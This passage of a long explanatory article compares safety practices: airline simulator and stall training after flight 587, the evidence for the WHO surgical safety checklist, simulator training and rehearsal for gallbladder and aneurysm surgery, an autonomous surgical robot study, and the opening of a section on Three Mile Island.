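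Nobody can know what the first officer was thinking, so the exercise's influence on him is only a possibility. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named two contributing factors, the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's training programme. The rudder pedals needed less force than those of any other airliner the investigators evaluated, and they became more sensitive as speed increased. Pilots had not had adequate training on this. American's classroom teaching had also encouraged them to use the rudder to help control a roll. The first officer also had a tendency to overreact to wake turbulence. Thousands of other pilots at American went through the same programme, so the exercise alone cannot explain the accident.

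American had received warnings four years earlier. In May 1997 one of its managers told the chief pilot that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main way to control a roll when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. The manager added that the simulators did not behave like the aircraft in these conditions and would probably give pilots false confidence. The following month, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that simulators were "particularly inaccurate" when an aircraft moves sharply sideways through the air, as flight 587 later did.

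In August 1997 Boeing, Airbus and the FAA wrote jointly to American, calling the programme "excellent" but criticising its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or alone, and added a segment on applying the rudder gently to its training video. American kept the simulator exercise. The first officer went through the programme's simulator training four times between 1997 and 2000, and was due to repeat it about two weeks after the accident.

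After the accident, American changed the exercise. The instructor no longer mentions a heavy jet, and now puts the aircraft into an unusual position, freezes the simulator so the pilot can study the situation, and then hands over working controls. The NTSB suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer screen, might be better for some of this teaching because it was less likely to introduce incorrect information. A less realistic device may be safer when nobody knows how the real aircraft behaves, since pilots are less likely to trust what they feel in it.

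### How regulators changed the training

Two accidents in 2009 led regulators to require more training of this kind. Near Buffalo, New York, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. Less than four months later, Air France flight 447 stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic. Congress passed a law on pilot training in 2010, and the FAA followed with guidance on stalls and a rule that required US airlines to include full stalls in simulator training by early 2019. American Airlines had left them out in 2001 because its simulators could not reproduce them, so the new rule depended on better stall software.

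Older training covered only the approach to a stall, typically between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. A speaker in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* points out that recent accidents had happened at other altitudes, and that the older training did not stress that startled pilots instinctively pull up. Instructors now tell pilots to expect this reaction. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* warns that training can still make stalls seem mild and easy to escape, when in a real one the controls may barely respond.

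Landman (2023) points out that full-stall training may create a bad habit. Pilots have to react at once to a stall warning, but to practise recovering from a full stall, they may have to fly on past the warning into the stall.

Regulators have also tried to make training less predictable. In 2013 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, published a manual on evidence-based training. In this approach, airlines use accident and flight data to choose what pilots practise, and instructors assess broad skills as well as prescribed manoeuvres. The manual recommends varying the type and timing of scenarios, which fits the 2018 results. European rules now require airlines to address surprise and startle in several parts of their training, according to NLR's *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European regulator.

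For that study, NLR and the airline KLM developed a short technique for pilots to use after a surprise, and taught it to 40 volunteer KLM pilots within the time of an ordinary recurrent session. Pilots who applied it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching worked better when the pilots also had coaching in the simulator. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the technique to become more effective. The researchers tested it only in simulators, so they could not show that it helps in flight.

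The industry is still debating how to judge simulator training. In Halldale's *Beyond the Simulator*, published on 30 November 2026, Lufthansa Group's head of training development, Gilad Scherpf, says the usual measures are completion rates, pass scores and simulator hours. These are easy to count, and airlines and training companies also use hours for billing. Scherpf would prefer to use anonymous observation of crews on ordinary flights, together with safety reports and the data that aircraft record. Edward Sproul of CAE, which makes simulators and trains pilots, recommends similar sources but warns that observation is expensive, that observers are often not qualified instructors, and that safety reports depend on how willing pilots are to file them. Ordinary flights could show whether pilots keep up their everyday skills, but they include too few engine failures and stalls to show how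 well pilots would handle them.

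## The surgical safety checklist

Simulators prepare pilots for emergencies, but experienced crews have also crashed because someone forgot a routine step. Airlines use checklists to catch these lapses, and in 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced one for surgery. Hospitals around the world now use it, although researchers disagree about how many deaths it prevents.

### Origins in aviation

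On 30 October 1935, the US Army was testing Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The crew took off with the gust lock on. This device holds the tail surfaces still while an aircraft is parked in the wind, so the pilots could not lower the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, and two of the crew died. The test pilots were experienced and knew about the lock, but they forgot to release it. Army pilots then wrote short lists of steps for flying the aircraft, which went into service as the B-17.

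*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) mentions US Air Service lists from 1920, although popular histories often date the checklist from this crash. The 1920 lists included the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument". Researchers paid the checklist little attention for decades. When Wiener testified to investigators after a crash in 1987, he could name no research on how to design a checklist.

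In that crash, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Northwest crews usually completed the taxi checklist, which covered the flaps, within a minute or two of starting to move. This crew had to deal with new weather information and runway data first. By the time they had finished, the aircraft had passed the part of the airport where pilots normally thought of the checklist, and they forgot to run it.

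### How pilots skip checklists

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

Some crews recited the checklist from memory. At night, a pilot might take out the card but leave the reading light off. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot. When one pilot read out an item, the other often gave the correct answer without looking at the switch, and the first pilot did not look up to check. Some pilots called out several items at once and got several answers back. All these habits make the checklist depend on memory, which it is supposed to replace.

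The researchers did not report how often each habit occurred, and other airlines may have been more disciplined. But their explanation probably applies widely. On most flights, the pilots have already set every switch correctly by the time they read the list, so skipping it seems safe, and no one from the company is there to make them read it. Anyone who gives written rules to an AI agent also needs a way to check that the agent follows them.

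A paper checklist also doesn't show where a crew stopped. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet, although the centre fuel tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. A control knob had come off during takeoff and distracted the pilots. The first officer then had to interrupt the climb checklist, and apparently left the pumps for that tank off. The crew found the problem with an emergency checklist, and the engines restarted at about 12,000 feet. One airline told its pilots to restart a checklist after any interruption, which is practical only if the list is short.

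### The three pauses in an operation

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the WHO's 19-item list, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points. Each point comes just before a step that would make an error harder to correct.

The first pause, called the sign in, happens before the anaesthetic. The patient, still awake, confirms their name, the operation, the part of the body and their consent. This can catch a mix-up between two patients or between left and right. The nurse and the anaesthetist also check that somebody has marked the site on the skin and that the pulse oximeter, a sensor that measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They ask whether the patient has allergies, whether it may be hard to help the patient breathe, and whether heavy bleeding is likely. If it is, they make sure fluids and a way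 of giving them are ready. A team that discovers a breathing problem after the drugs have taken effect may have only minutes to solve it.

The time out comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room stops, gives their name and role, and again confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises any concerns, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and the equipment is there. The team also checks that the right scans are on display and that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. This pause can prevent an operation on the wrong side, an infection, or a search for missing equipment while the patient bleeds. The introductions may also make it easier for people to speak up later.

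At the sign out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the team has recorded the procedure and that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete. A wrong count may mean that a sponge is still inside the patient. The nurse also asks about faulty equipment and reads the labels on any tissue samples, because a wrong name could lead doctors to give one patient another's diagnosis. Finally, the surgeon, the nurse and the anaesthetist go over their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

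Most of these checks catch forgotten steps and misunderstandings, but they do little for a patient whose surgeon chooses the wrong operation or performs it badly.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the list in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards, all aged 16 or over and having non-cardiac surgery. The share of patients who had a major complication or died fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, with deaths alone falling from 1.5% to 0.8%.

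Four countries had already set up national programmes when the results appeared. The surgeon Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted in introducing these checklists", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

The researchers also recorded how many patients received all six basic safety measures, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count. They published each hospital's results under a number instead of its name.

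| Hospital | All six measures, before → after | Any complication, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Hospital 5 had 9% of the patients but accounted for more than a third of the average fall in complications. Without this hospital, the complication rate would have fallen from about 10% to 7%. No patient there received all six measures in either period, but the share who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics are known to prevent such infections, so the checklist probably caused this part of the improvement.

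The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Complications fell by 40%, even though staff already took all six measures for 94% of patients and that rate barely changed. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how consistently teams carried them out. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that surgery was unlikely to improve so much on its own in less than a year. The improvement could also have come from the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know that somebody is studying them. The results did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the staff knew that their hospital was introducing a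 new safety programme.

### No clear benefit in Ontario

Hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the government prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals. It covered more than 200,000 operations, about 28 times as many as the eight-hospital study.

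Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five such changes.

These results rule out an effect on deaths as large as the one Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for the checklist as Ontario used it, but a smaller effect remains possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The small observed fall, if real, amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, and even 200,000 operations were too few to distinguish a benefit of that size from none.

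Many supporters of the checklist questioned whether Ontario's surgical teams had really used it. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted these self-reported figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor use might explain their result. They cited a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

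Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose teams had completed the checklist. The other patients may have been sicker to begin with, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist when they are rushing to save someone who is already dying. Urbach and colleagues thought this probably explained much of the difference, which would weaken the evidence that completing the checklist prevents deaths.

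### The Norwegian trial

Randomly assigning operations to be done with or without a checklist can separate its effect from differences between patients, but surgeons who have learned the checklist cannot easily work as if they hadn't. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stepped-wedge design instead. Five surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals began without the checklist and adopted it one at a time, three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. Throughout the changeover, the researchers could compare departments that had adopted the checklist with those that had not.

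Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which teams used all three parts. The second figure leaves out 820 operations in which teams used only part of the checklist or none of it. Including them raises the rate to 12.4%, which is a fairer comparison because the patients counted no longer depend on whether teams completed the checklist. Average hospital stays fell from 7.8 days to 7.0. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

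The two complication rates imply that about 15% of patients in those 820 operations had complications. That is higher than the rate with the full list but well below 19.9%, so something besides the list must have differed. One difference was the type of surgery. Orthopaedic surgeons adopted the list first, so they performed over half of the later operations but only a third of the earlier ones. Their patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. When the researchers adjusted for this and for the patients' age and health, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the list as with the full list.

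This is better evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison, but the researchers randomised only five departments, which protects much less against chance differences than randomising thousands of patients would. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) describes a smaller randomised trial in India, with 700 patients having digestive surgery. In that trial, 5.7% of patients treated with the checklist died, compared with 10% of those treated without it, but the overall complication rate did not fall significantly.

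### Why the results differ

The studies counted different things as complications, which is partly why their starting rates range from 4% to 20%. Haynes and colleagues trained staff to look for major complications. The Norwegian researchers also counted minor ones, such as urinary infections. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which they acknowledge are less reliable and may have hidden a change.

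Surgery was also becoming safer for other reasons. Auckland City Hospital in New Zealand was one of the eight hospitals in the original study, and Moore and colleagues later compared about 20,000 of its patients from before and after the checklist was introduced. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients in the later group spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital. But results at Auckland improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced, so a simple comparison of the two periods would overstate its effect.

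Data from a longer period can show whether an existing trend changed. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues tracked deaths in Scottish hospitals from 2000 to 2014. The share of surgical patients who died fell from 0.76% to 0.46%, and it fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. The death rate among patients who had no surgery did not improve in the same way, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, and other measures in the programme may have contributed to the decline.

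Many hospitals trained their teams to communicate better when they introduced the list, and a small American study by Bliss and colleagues suggests how much this training could matter. In earlier operations at their hospital, 23.6% of patients had complications. After three training sessions, the rate was 15.9% in operations without the list and 8.2% with it. These figures suggest, but only weakly, that the training and the list each produced half of the improvement, because the group treated with the list had only 73 patients, about six of whom had complications, and the researchers did not assign patients at random.

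Training and a checklist together do not always help. De Jager and colleagues describe a British study in which orthopaedic teams received the checklist, a day of teamwork training and weekly coaching for six weeks. Their complication rate rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while the rate in a comparison group fell slightly. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had an educational or other special programme for the checklist, although the province did not require formal team training. The quality of the training may matter more than whether a hospital offers any.

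Reviewers also reach different verdicts because they count differently. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but that count includes small falls that could be due to chance, such as the one in Ontario. De Jager and colleagues counted only statistically significant changes. They found that deaths fell in 4 of 18 studies and rose in one, and that complications fell in 10 of 20 studies and rose in one.

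De Jager and colleagues also concluded that the checklist seems to help more in developing countries. This is plausible, since hospitals that often omit basic steps have more to gain, and in the eight-hospital study the fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the poorer sites. But when De Jager and colleagues matched country names to the eight numbered hospitals, they wrongly assigned the results of hospital 1 to Jordan. Haynes and colleagues state that hospital 1 is in a high-income country.

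Pooling the studies in a meta-analysis does not solve these problems. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses. All three found roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist, and fewer complications. González Mariño rated confidence in each as "critically low", mainly because of how they combined mostly observational studies and handled publication bias. Hospitals are more likely to publish an improvement than a disappointing result, so a meta-analysis may average results that are already too favourable.

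The checklist probably prevents some complications, particularly where teams had been forgetting steps such as giving antibiotics. The evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker, and the early hope that it would cut them by nearly half now looks much too optimistic.

### Checklists for emergencies

The WHO list confirms routine steps. Pilots read lists of this kind on every flight, and they also carry emergency lists that tell them what to do when something goes wrong. Degani and Wiener write that crews grow careless with the routine lists, but know that misusing an emergency list, which they almost never need, could turn a fault into an accident.

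Surgical teams also face emergencies that any one person rarely sees. A patient's heart may stop, or an air bubble may enter the bloodstream. Some patients have a severe allergic reaction, and a few develop malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous overheating that certain anaesthetics can trigger. These crises happen fairly often in a large hospital, but an individual doctor or nurse may go years without one and then have to recall the right steps under great pressure.

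In 2013 Arriaga, Gawande and colleagues published a randomised trial of crisis checklists, in which 17 operating teams from three institutions handled 106 emergencies in a simulated operating room in Boston. Each team had anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and a person playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). The emergencies included severe allergic reaction, air embolism and cardiac arrest (NEJM Clinician). The researchers randomly assigned each team to use checklists in half of its scenarios and work from memory in the other half.

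Teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6% when they had the lists. Every team did better with the lists, and 97% of participants said they would want the staff to use one if they were the patient, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*.

This experiment avoids most of the problems with the studies of the WHO list. Each team served as its own comparison, and neither gradual improvement in surgery nor differences between patients could produce the result. The difference was very large. But the researchers measured whether teams took the right steps, and a simulation cannot show how many patients would have survived. Ho and Succi (2013), in *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations*, also point out that few surgeons volunteered, so most of the simulations had no real surgeon.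 Nurses and anaesthetists were responsible for most of the steps, and the researchers found no sign that a surgeon's presence changed the results.

The volunteers also knew they were in a simulator and could expect an emergency. Like the airline pilots in Casner's experiment, they might do worse if an emergency took an unfamiliar form, because somebody has to recognise the emergency before the team can choose the right list. For example, if a patient's blood pressure drops because of an allergic reaction, a team that suspects bleeding may carry out every step of the wrong list. Reactor operators face the same problem when they choose an emergency procedure.

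## Practising an operation before performing it

A surgeon can cut the wrong structure and seriously harm a patient even when the team has completed every item on the WHO checklist. To reduce that risk, surgeons practise on simulators, rehearse difficult cases, and put off irreversible steps until they are sure of the anatomy. Researchers have studied these methods closely in gallbladder removal, a common operation.

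### The cut that surgeons fear

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small openings with a camera and long instruments. The surgeon frees the cystic duct and the cystic artery from the tissue around them, closes both with clips, cuts them, and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

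The surgeon's great fear is mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it. The two lie close together, and inflammation can hide the boundary between them. After such a cut, bile leaks into the abdomen or backs up in the liver. Surgeons cannot restore the original duct, so they usually join a loop of intestine to what remains of it, and the join can narrow years later.

When surgeons took up the keyhole method in the 1980s, they learned by trial and error on their patients. Bile duct injuries then increased internationally, according to *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022). *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) points out that complications were especially common in surgeons' early keyhole operations.

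### Simulator training for beginners

Seymour's team tested whether simulator practice transfers to real operations. They randomly assigned 16 surgical residents (doctors training as surgeons) at Yale to ordinary training with or without added simulator sessions. The simulator was crude and showed no organs. Residents used two instrument handles and a foot pedal to position a virtual sphere inside a cube and touch it with a virtual electric hook. Those in the simulator group practised until they matched experienced surgeons' scores with both hands, twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour each.

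Each resident then removed a patient's gallbladder alongside a senior surgeon. Two reviewers watched videos of the operations and noted for each minute whether the resident had made any of eight defined errors. Neither the senior surgeons nor the reviewers knew how each resident had trained.

| | With simulator | Without simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, per operation | 1.19 | 7.38 |
| Failures to make progress, per operation | 0.25 | 2.19 |
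| Injuries to the gallbladder, total | 1 | 5 |
| Burns to other tissue, total | 1 | 5 |
| Takeovers by the senior surgeon, total | 0 | 6 |

The simulator group was also 29% faster, though that difference could be due to chance. Slower residents had more time to make errors, but this explains only a small part of the sixfold difference in errors.

Moving a sphere around probably taught the residents to steer long instruments while watching a flat screen, a skill every keyhole operation requires. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence* (Thomas, 2013) cites a review in which highly realistic simulators had only a modest advantage over simple ones, and in most studies the difference was not statistically significant.

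However, the reviewers scored only the last part of the operation, after the resident had cut the cystic duct and artery. The trial therefore did not test the step at which surgeons injure the bile duct.

*Randomized clinical trial of virtual reality simulation for laparoscopic skills training* (Grantcharov, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2004) used the same simulator, but each of its 16 trainees operated on a patient both before and after the training period. The trial could therefore compare how much each trainee improved, which matters in a small trial because one group may start out more skilled by chance. The trainees who practised on the simulator reduced their errors and wasted movements more than the others did, and worked faster. But Humm and colleagues note that this trial also left out the dissection around the cystic duct and artery, where both trainees and senior surgeons make more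 errors.

Humm's team found 18 randomised trials of virtual-reality training for this operation. When they pooled the results, trainees who had used a simulator scored higher on one scale of surgical skill and finished about eight minutes sooner than those with no extra training. Scores on a second scale did not differ significantly. Virtual reality was no better than cheaper practice methods, such as a box with real instruments and a camera. Many participants were medical students, and many of the test operations were on pigs or pig organs. Results favoured the simulator in five of the six trials that compared it with no extra training and tested participants by having them operate on patients.

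Humm and colleagues did not pool the error counts. Their stated reasons included the incorrect claim that Seymour's residents had operated on a pig organ. The only other trial that counted errors the same way was Swedish, and it covered each resident's first ten operations in full. Residents without simulator training made about three times as many errors as those with it, but the difference was not significant within any single phase, including the clipping and cutting. With only 13 residents, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference there.

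### What small trials can show about harm

These trials are good evidence that simulator practice makes beginners less clumsy, but almost no evidence on whether it prevents serious injuries, because such injuries are rare.

Suppose that surgeons injure the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations. The probability of seeing even one injury in 16 operations is

1 − 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a training method that halved the rate, researchers would need roughly 16,000 operations in each group. If every trainee contributed ten operations, they would need more than 3,000 trainees.

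Senior surgeons also stand beside the trainees to stop errors from becoming injuries. They took over six times in Seymour's trial, always from residents without simulator training. Their presence gives trainees something close to a retry, but it hides how much harm the trainees would have done alone.

Researchers therefore count small errors and assume that fewer errors will mean fewer injuries. The assumption is reasonable for burns and tears, which come from poor control of the instruments. It is less convincing for bile duct injuries, because a surgeon with excellent control can still clip and cut the wrong duct.

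### Rehearsing one patient's operation

Surgical teams can use a simulator to rehearse a particular patient's operation, as well as for general training. This is most developed for the repair of aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's largest artery. In the less invasive form of repair, doctors use X-ray images to guide a folded tube, called a stent graft, through the patient's arteries and then open it inside the bulge. They can practise the procedure first in a simulator, on a virtual model built from the patient's scan.

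*Simulation-Based Virtual-Reality Patient-Specific Rehearsal Prior to Endovascular Procedures* (Nielsen, Lönn and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 11 studies of this kind. The largest, a randomised trial by Desender and colleagues, compared two groups of 50 patients, one whose teams had rehearsed and one whose teams had not. The teams that had rehearsed made 26% fewer minor errors and 76% fewer major ones. They also needed fewer X-ray images to position the graft, but their procedures were not significantly shorter.

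The rehearsals led the teams to adjust their plans in 88% of cases, while flaws were still easy to fix. The teams carried out 92% of those adjustments in the real procedure. In an earlier pilot study, a rehearsal led doctors to postpone one patient's repair.

Two patients in the rehearsal group and one in the other group died within 30 days. The trial was far too small to detect an effect on deaths, so the case for rehearsal depends on the reduction in errors.

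Surgeons can also rehearse in their heads. In *Patient-specific mental rehearsal with interactive visual aids* (2017), Yiasemidou, Galli and colleagues taught 16 medical students to remove a gallbladder on a simulator. Before each of three test operations, all the students talked through a 14-step list, imagining what they would see and feel. Half also studied a 3D model of the anatomy they would operate on, while the others were only told what was unusual about it.

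With normal anatomy, the model made no significant difference. When the cystic duct was unusually short, students who had seen the model averaged 26.3 points for the quality of their surgery, compared with 20.5 for the others. With two cystic arteries instead of one, the averages were 30.5 and 24.8. In both unusual cases, the students who had not seen the model also did significantly more damage to vital structures.

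Since every student rehearsed mentally, the experiment shows the benefit of the model and not of mental rehearsal itself. Each group had only eight students, so a smaller benefit with normal anatomy may have gone undetected. The model would plausibly help less there, because the students had already performed the normal operation ten times on the simulator and had little new to learn from a model. For experienced surgeons too, rehearsal may be most useful when a patient differs from the ones they know.

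### Waiting for the critical view

Even a well-prepared surgeon can misread inflamed tissue, so surgeons have also changed the operation itself. In 1995 the American surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues described the critical view of safety, which a surgeon should obtain before clipping or cutting anything. It has three requirements:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the liver and the duct that carries bile out of it.
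- The surgeon has separated the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the liver surface is visible behind it.
- Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

If all three are met, the two structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The common bile duct does not end in the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has mistaken it for the cystic duct usually cannot complete the view.

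The surgeon commits in stages and makes a go/no-go decision just before the irreversible step. A pilot near V1, the highest speed at which a takeoff can be safely abandoned, has about a second to act, but a surgeon can usually stop, look again and ask a colleague. The surgeon can also inject dye into the bile ducts and take an X-ray.

If the view remains unclear, the surgeon does a less extensive operation instead. In a subtotal cholecystectomy, the surgeon opens the gallbladder, removes the stones and most of the wall, and leaves the part nearest the ducts in place. Bile may leak for a while, and stones can form again in the remnant, but doctors can usually treat both problems. The surgeon can also drain the gallbladder and operate again weeks later, when the inflammation has settled. Surgeons can switch to open surgery through a larger cut too, but badly scarred anatomy is still hard to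 make out.

Bile duct injuries are too rare for anyone to have tested the critical view in a large enough randomised trial, so its support comes mainly from anatomy and observational studies. Clearing the triangle can injure a duct when the tissue is badly inflamed, so the surgeon may need to stop before reaching the view. The same surgeon judges whether the view is complete, and someone who has already misidentified a duct may see what they expect. Software could give a second opinion, and *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) cites an international benchmark for AI systems that assess the critical view.

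A fallback is also safe only if the surgeon can perform it competently. According to *Simulation-Based Training in Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* (Sidik, Khavandeev and colleagues, 2025), the number of open aneurysm repairs in the United States fell by almost 80% between 2003 and 2013 as doctors turned to stent grafts. By 2014, nearly half of senior trainees in vascular surgery had performed fewer than five open repairs, though the operation can still save a patient whose aneurysm has burst. Simulators can fill some of the gap, but Thomas warns that people may quickly lose skills learned in a simulator if they stop practising, and may not notice the loss.

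### Introducing new operations in stages

Every new operation has a first patient. A new drug must pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, but surgeons have traditionally been much freer to try a new technique. Keyhole gallbladder removal, for example, spread quickly before anyone had good figures on how often it injured the bile duct. In 2009 a group of surgeons and researchers who had met in Oxford published a framework for introducing operations more carefully, called IDEAL after the initials of its stages.

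| Stage | Who has the operation | What surgeons try to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One or a few carefully chosen patients | Whether it can be done at all |
| Development | A small group, usually with a few surgeons | How to refine the technique |
| Exploration | More patients, with more surgeons | How long it takes to learn, and whom it suits |
| Assessment | Enough patients for a comparative trial, randomised if possible | Whether it is better than the existing treatment |
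| Long-term study | All suitable patients | Rare or late harms |

A later version added a stage for laboratory and animal work before the first patient. During development, surgeons should report every case in order, including the failures, and say when and why they changed the technique. Other surgeons can then avoid repeating those failures.

The early stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Suppose that a new technique doubles the rate of bile duct injury from 3 to 6 in 1,000. In its first 30 patients, the chance of seeing any injury is only about 17%, and a single injury would not prove that the technique was worse. Only the later stages include enough patients to detect such a difference, and by then many people have had the operation. IDEAL is a set of recommendations, so surgeons can ignore it unless a hospital, journal or funder insists.

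### A robot that clips and cuts

Most surgical robots on the market have no autonomy, and surgeons control their every movement, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review. *World First* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that surgeons also controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026.

In *SRT-H*, a team led from Johns Hopkins University (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an AI system to carry out one phase of gallbladder removal with a standard surgical robot. The phase has 17 tasks, in which the robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does the same to the artery, returning to a starting position between steps. The system completed the phase on all eight pig organs in the test, none of which had been in its training data.

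Every three seconds, a planner examines recent camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip, and a second model turns it into movements. The researchers trained both models on recordings of people operating the robot on 34 other pig organs. Some recordings began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, followed by a demonstration of how to recover. Videos published with *SRT-H* (2025) show the robot aiming a clip at both tubes at once and then correcting itself to take only one. The robot can make such corrections only until the clip closes or the scissors cut.

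People reloaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The organs were outside the body, so there was no bleeding to control and no breathing to move the tissue.

Eight successes out of eight also leave a lot of room for failure. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

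1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

or nearly one operation in three. Long procedures make reliability harder to achieve. A robot that succeeded at each of 17 independent tasks 99% of the time would complete all of them only about 84% of the time.

In January 2026, the team published its training data, described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). People dissected each training organ until they had the critical view of safety, and only then began recording. They excluded about 10% of organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The robot therefore learned to clip and cut two tubes that people had already exposed. It did not learn to find them, and finding them is the step where surgeons make the mistake they fear most. It also had no practice with the kind of anatomy for which the students in Yiasemidou's experiment most needed a model.

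In IDEAL's terms, the Johns Hopkins robot is still at the stage before the first patient. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that another robot has since performed keyhole appendix surgery in a living body. It learned from demonstrations that people recorded without using the robot.

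## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

Reactor operators have less freedom to wait than surgeons, who can usually stop and look again if they cannot make out a patient's anatomy. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of its full power, and the core can melt if operators do not keep it covered with water. They may therefore have to act before they know what has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators acted on a wrong explanation for more than two hours. The American nuclear industry then rewrote its procedures so that crews would depend less on getting the diagnosis right.

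### How the operators misread the accident

Three Mile Island had pressurised water reactors. In this design, water flows through the core under such high pressure that it stays liquid at around 300°C. In the steam generators, it heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, keeps the pressure steady.

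Early on 28 March the feedwater pumps stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, all as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, according to a summary by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers.

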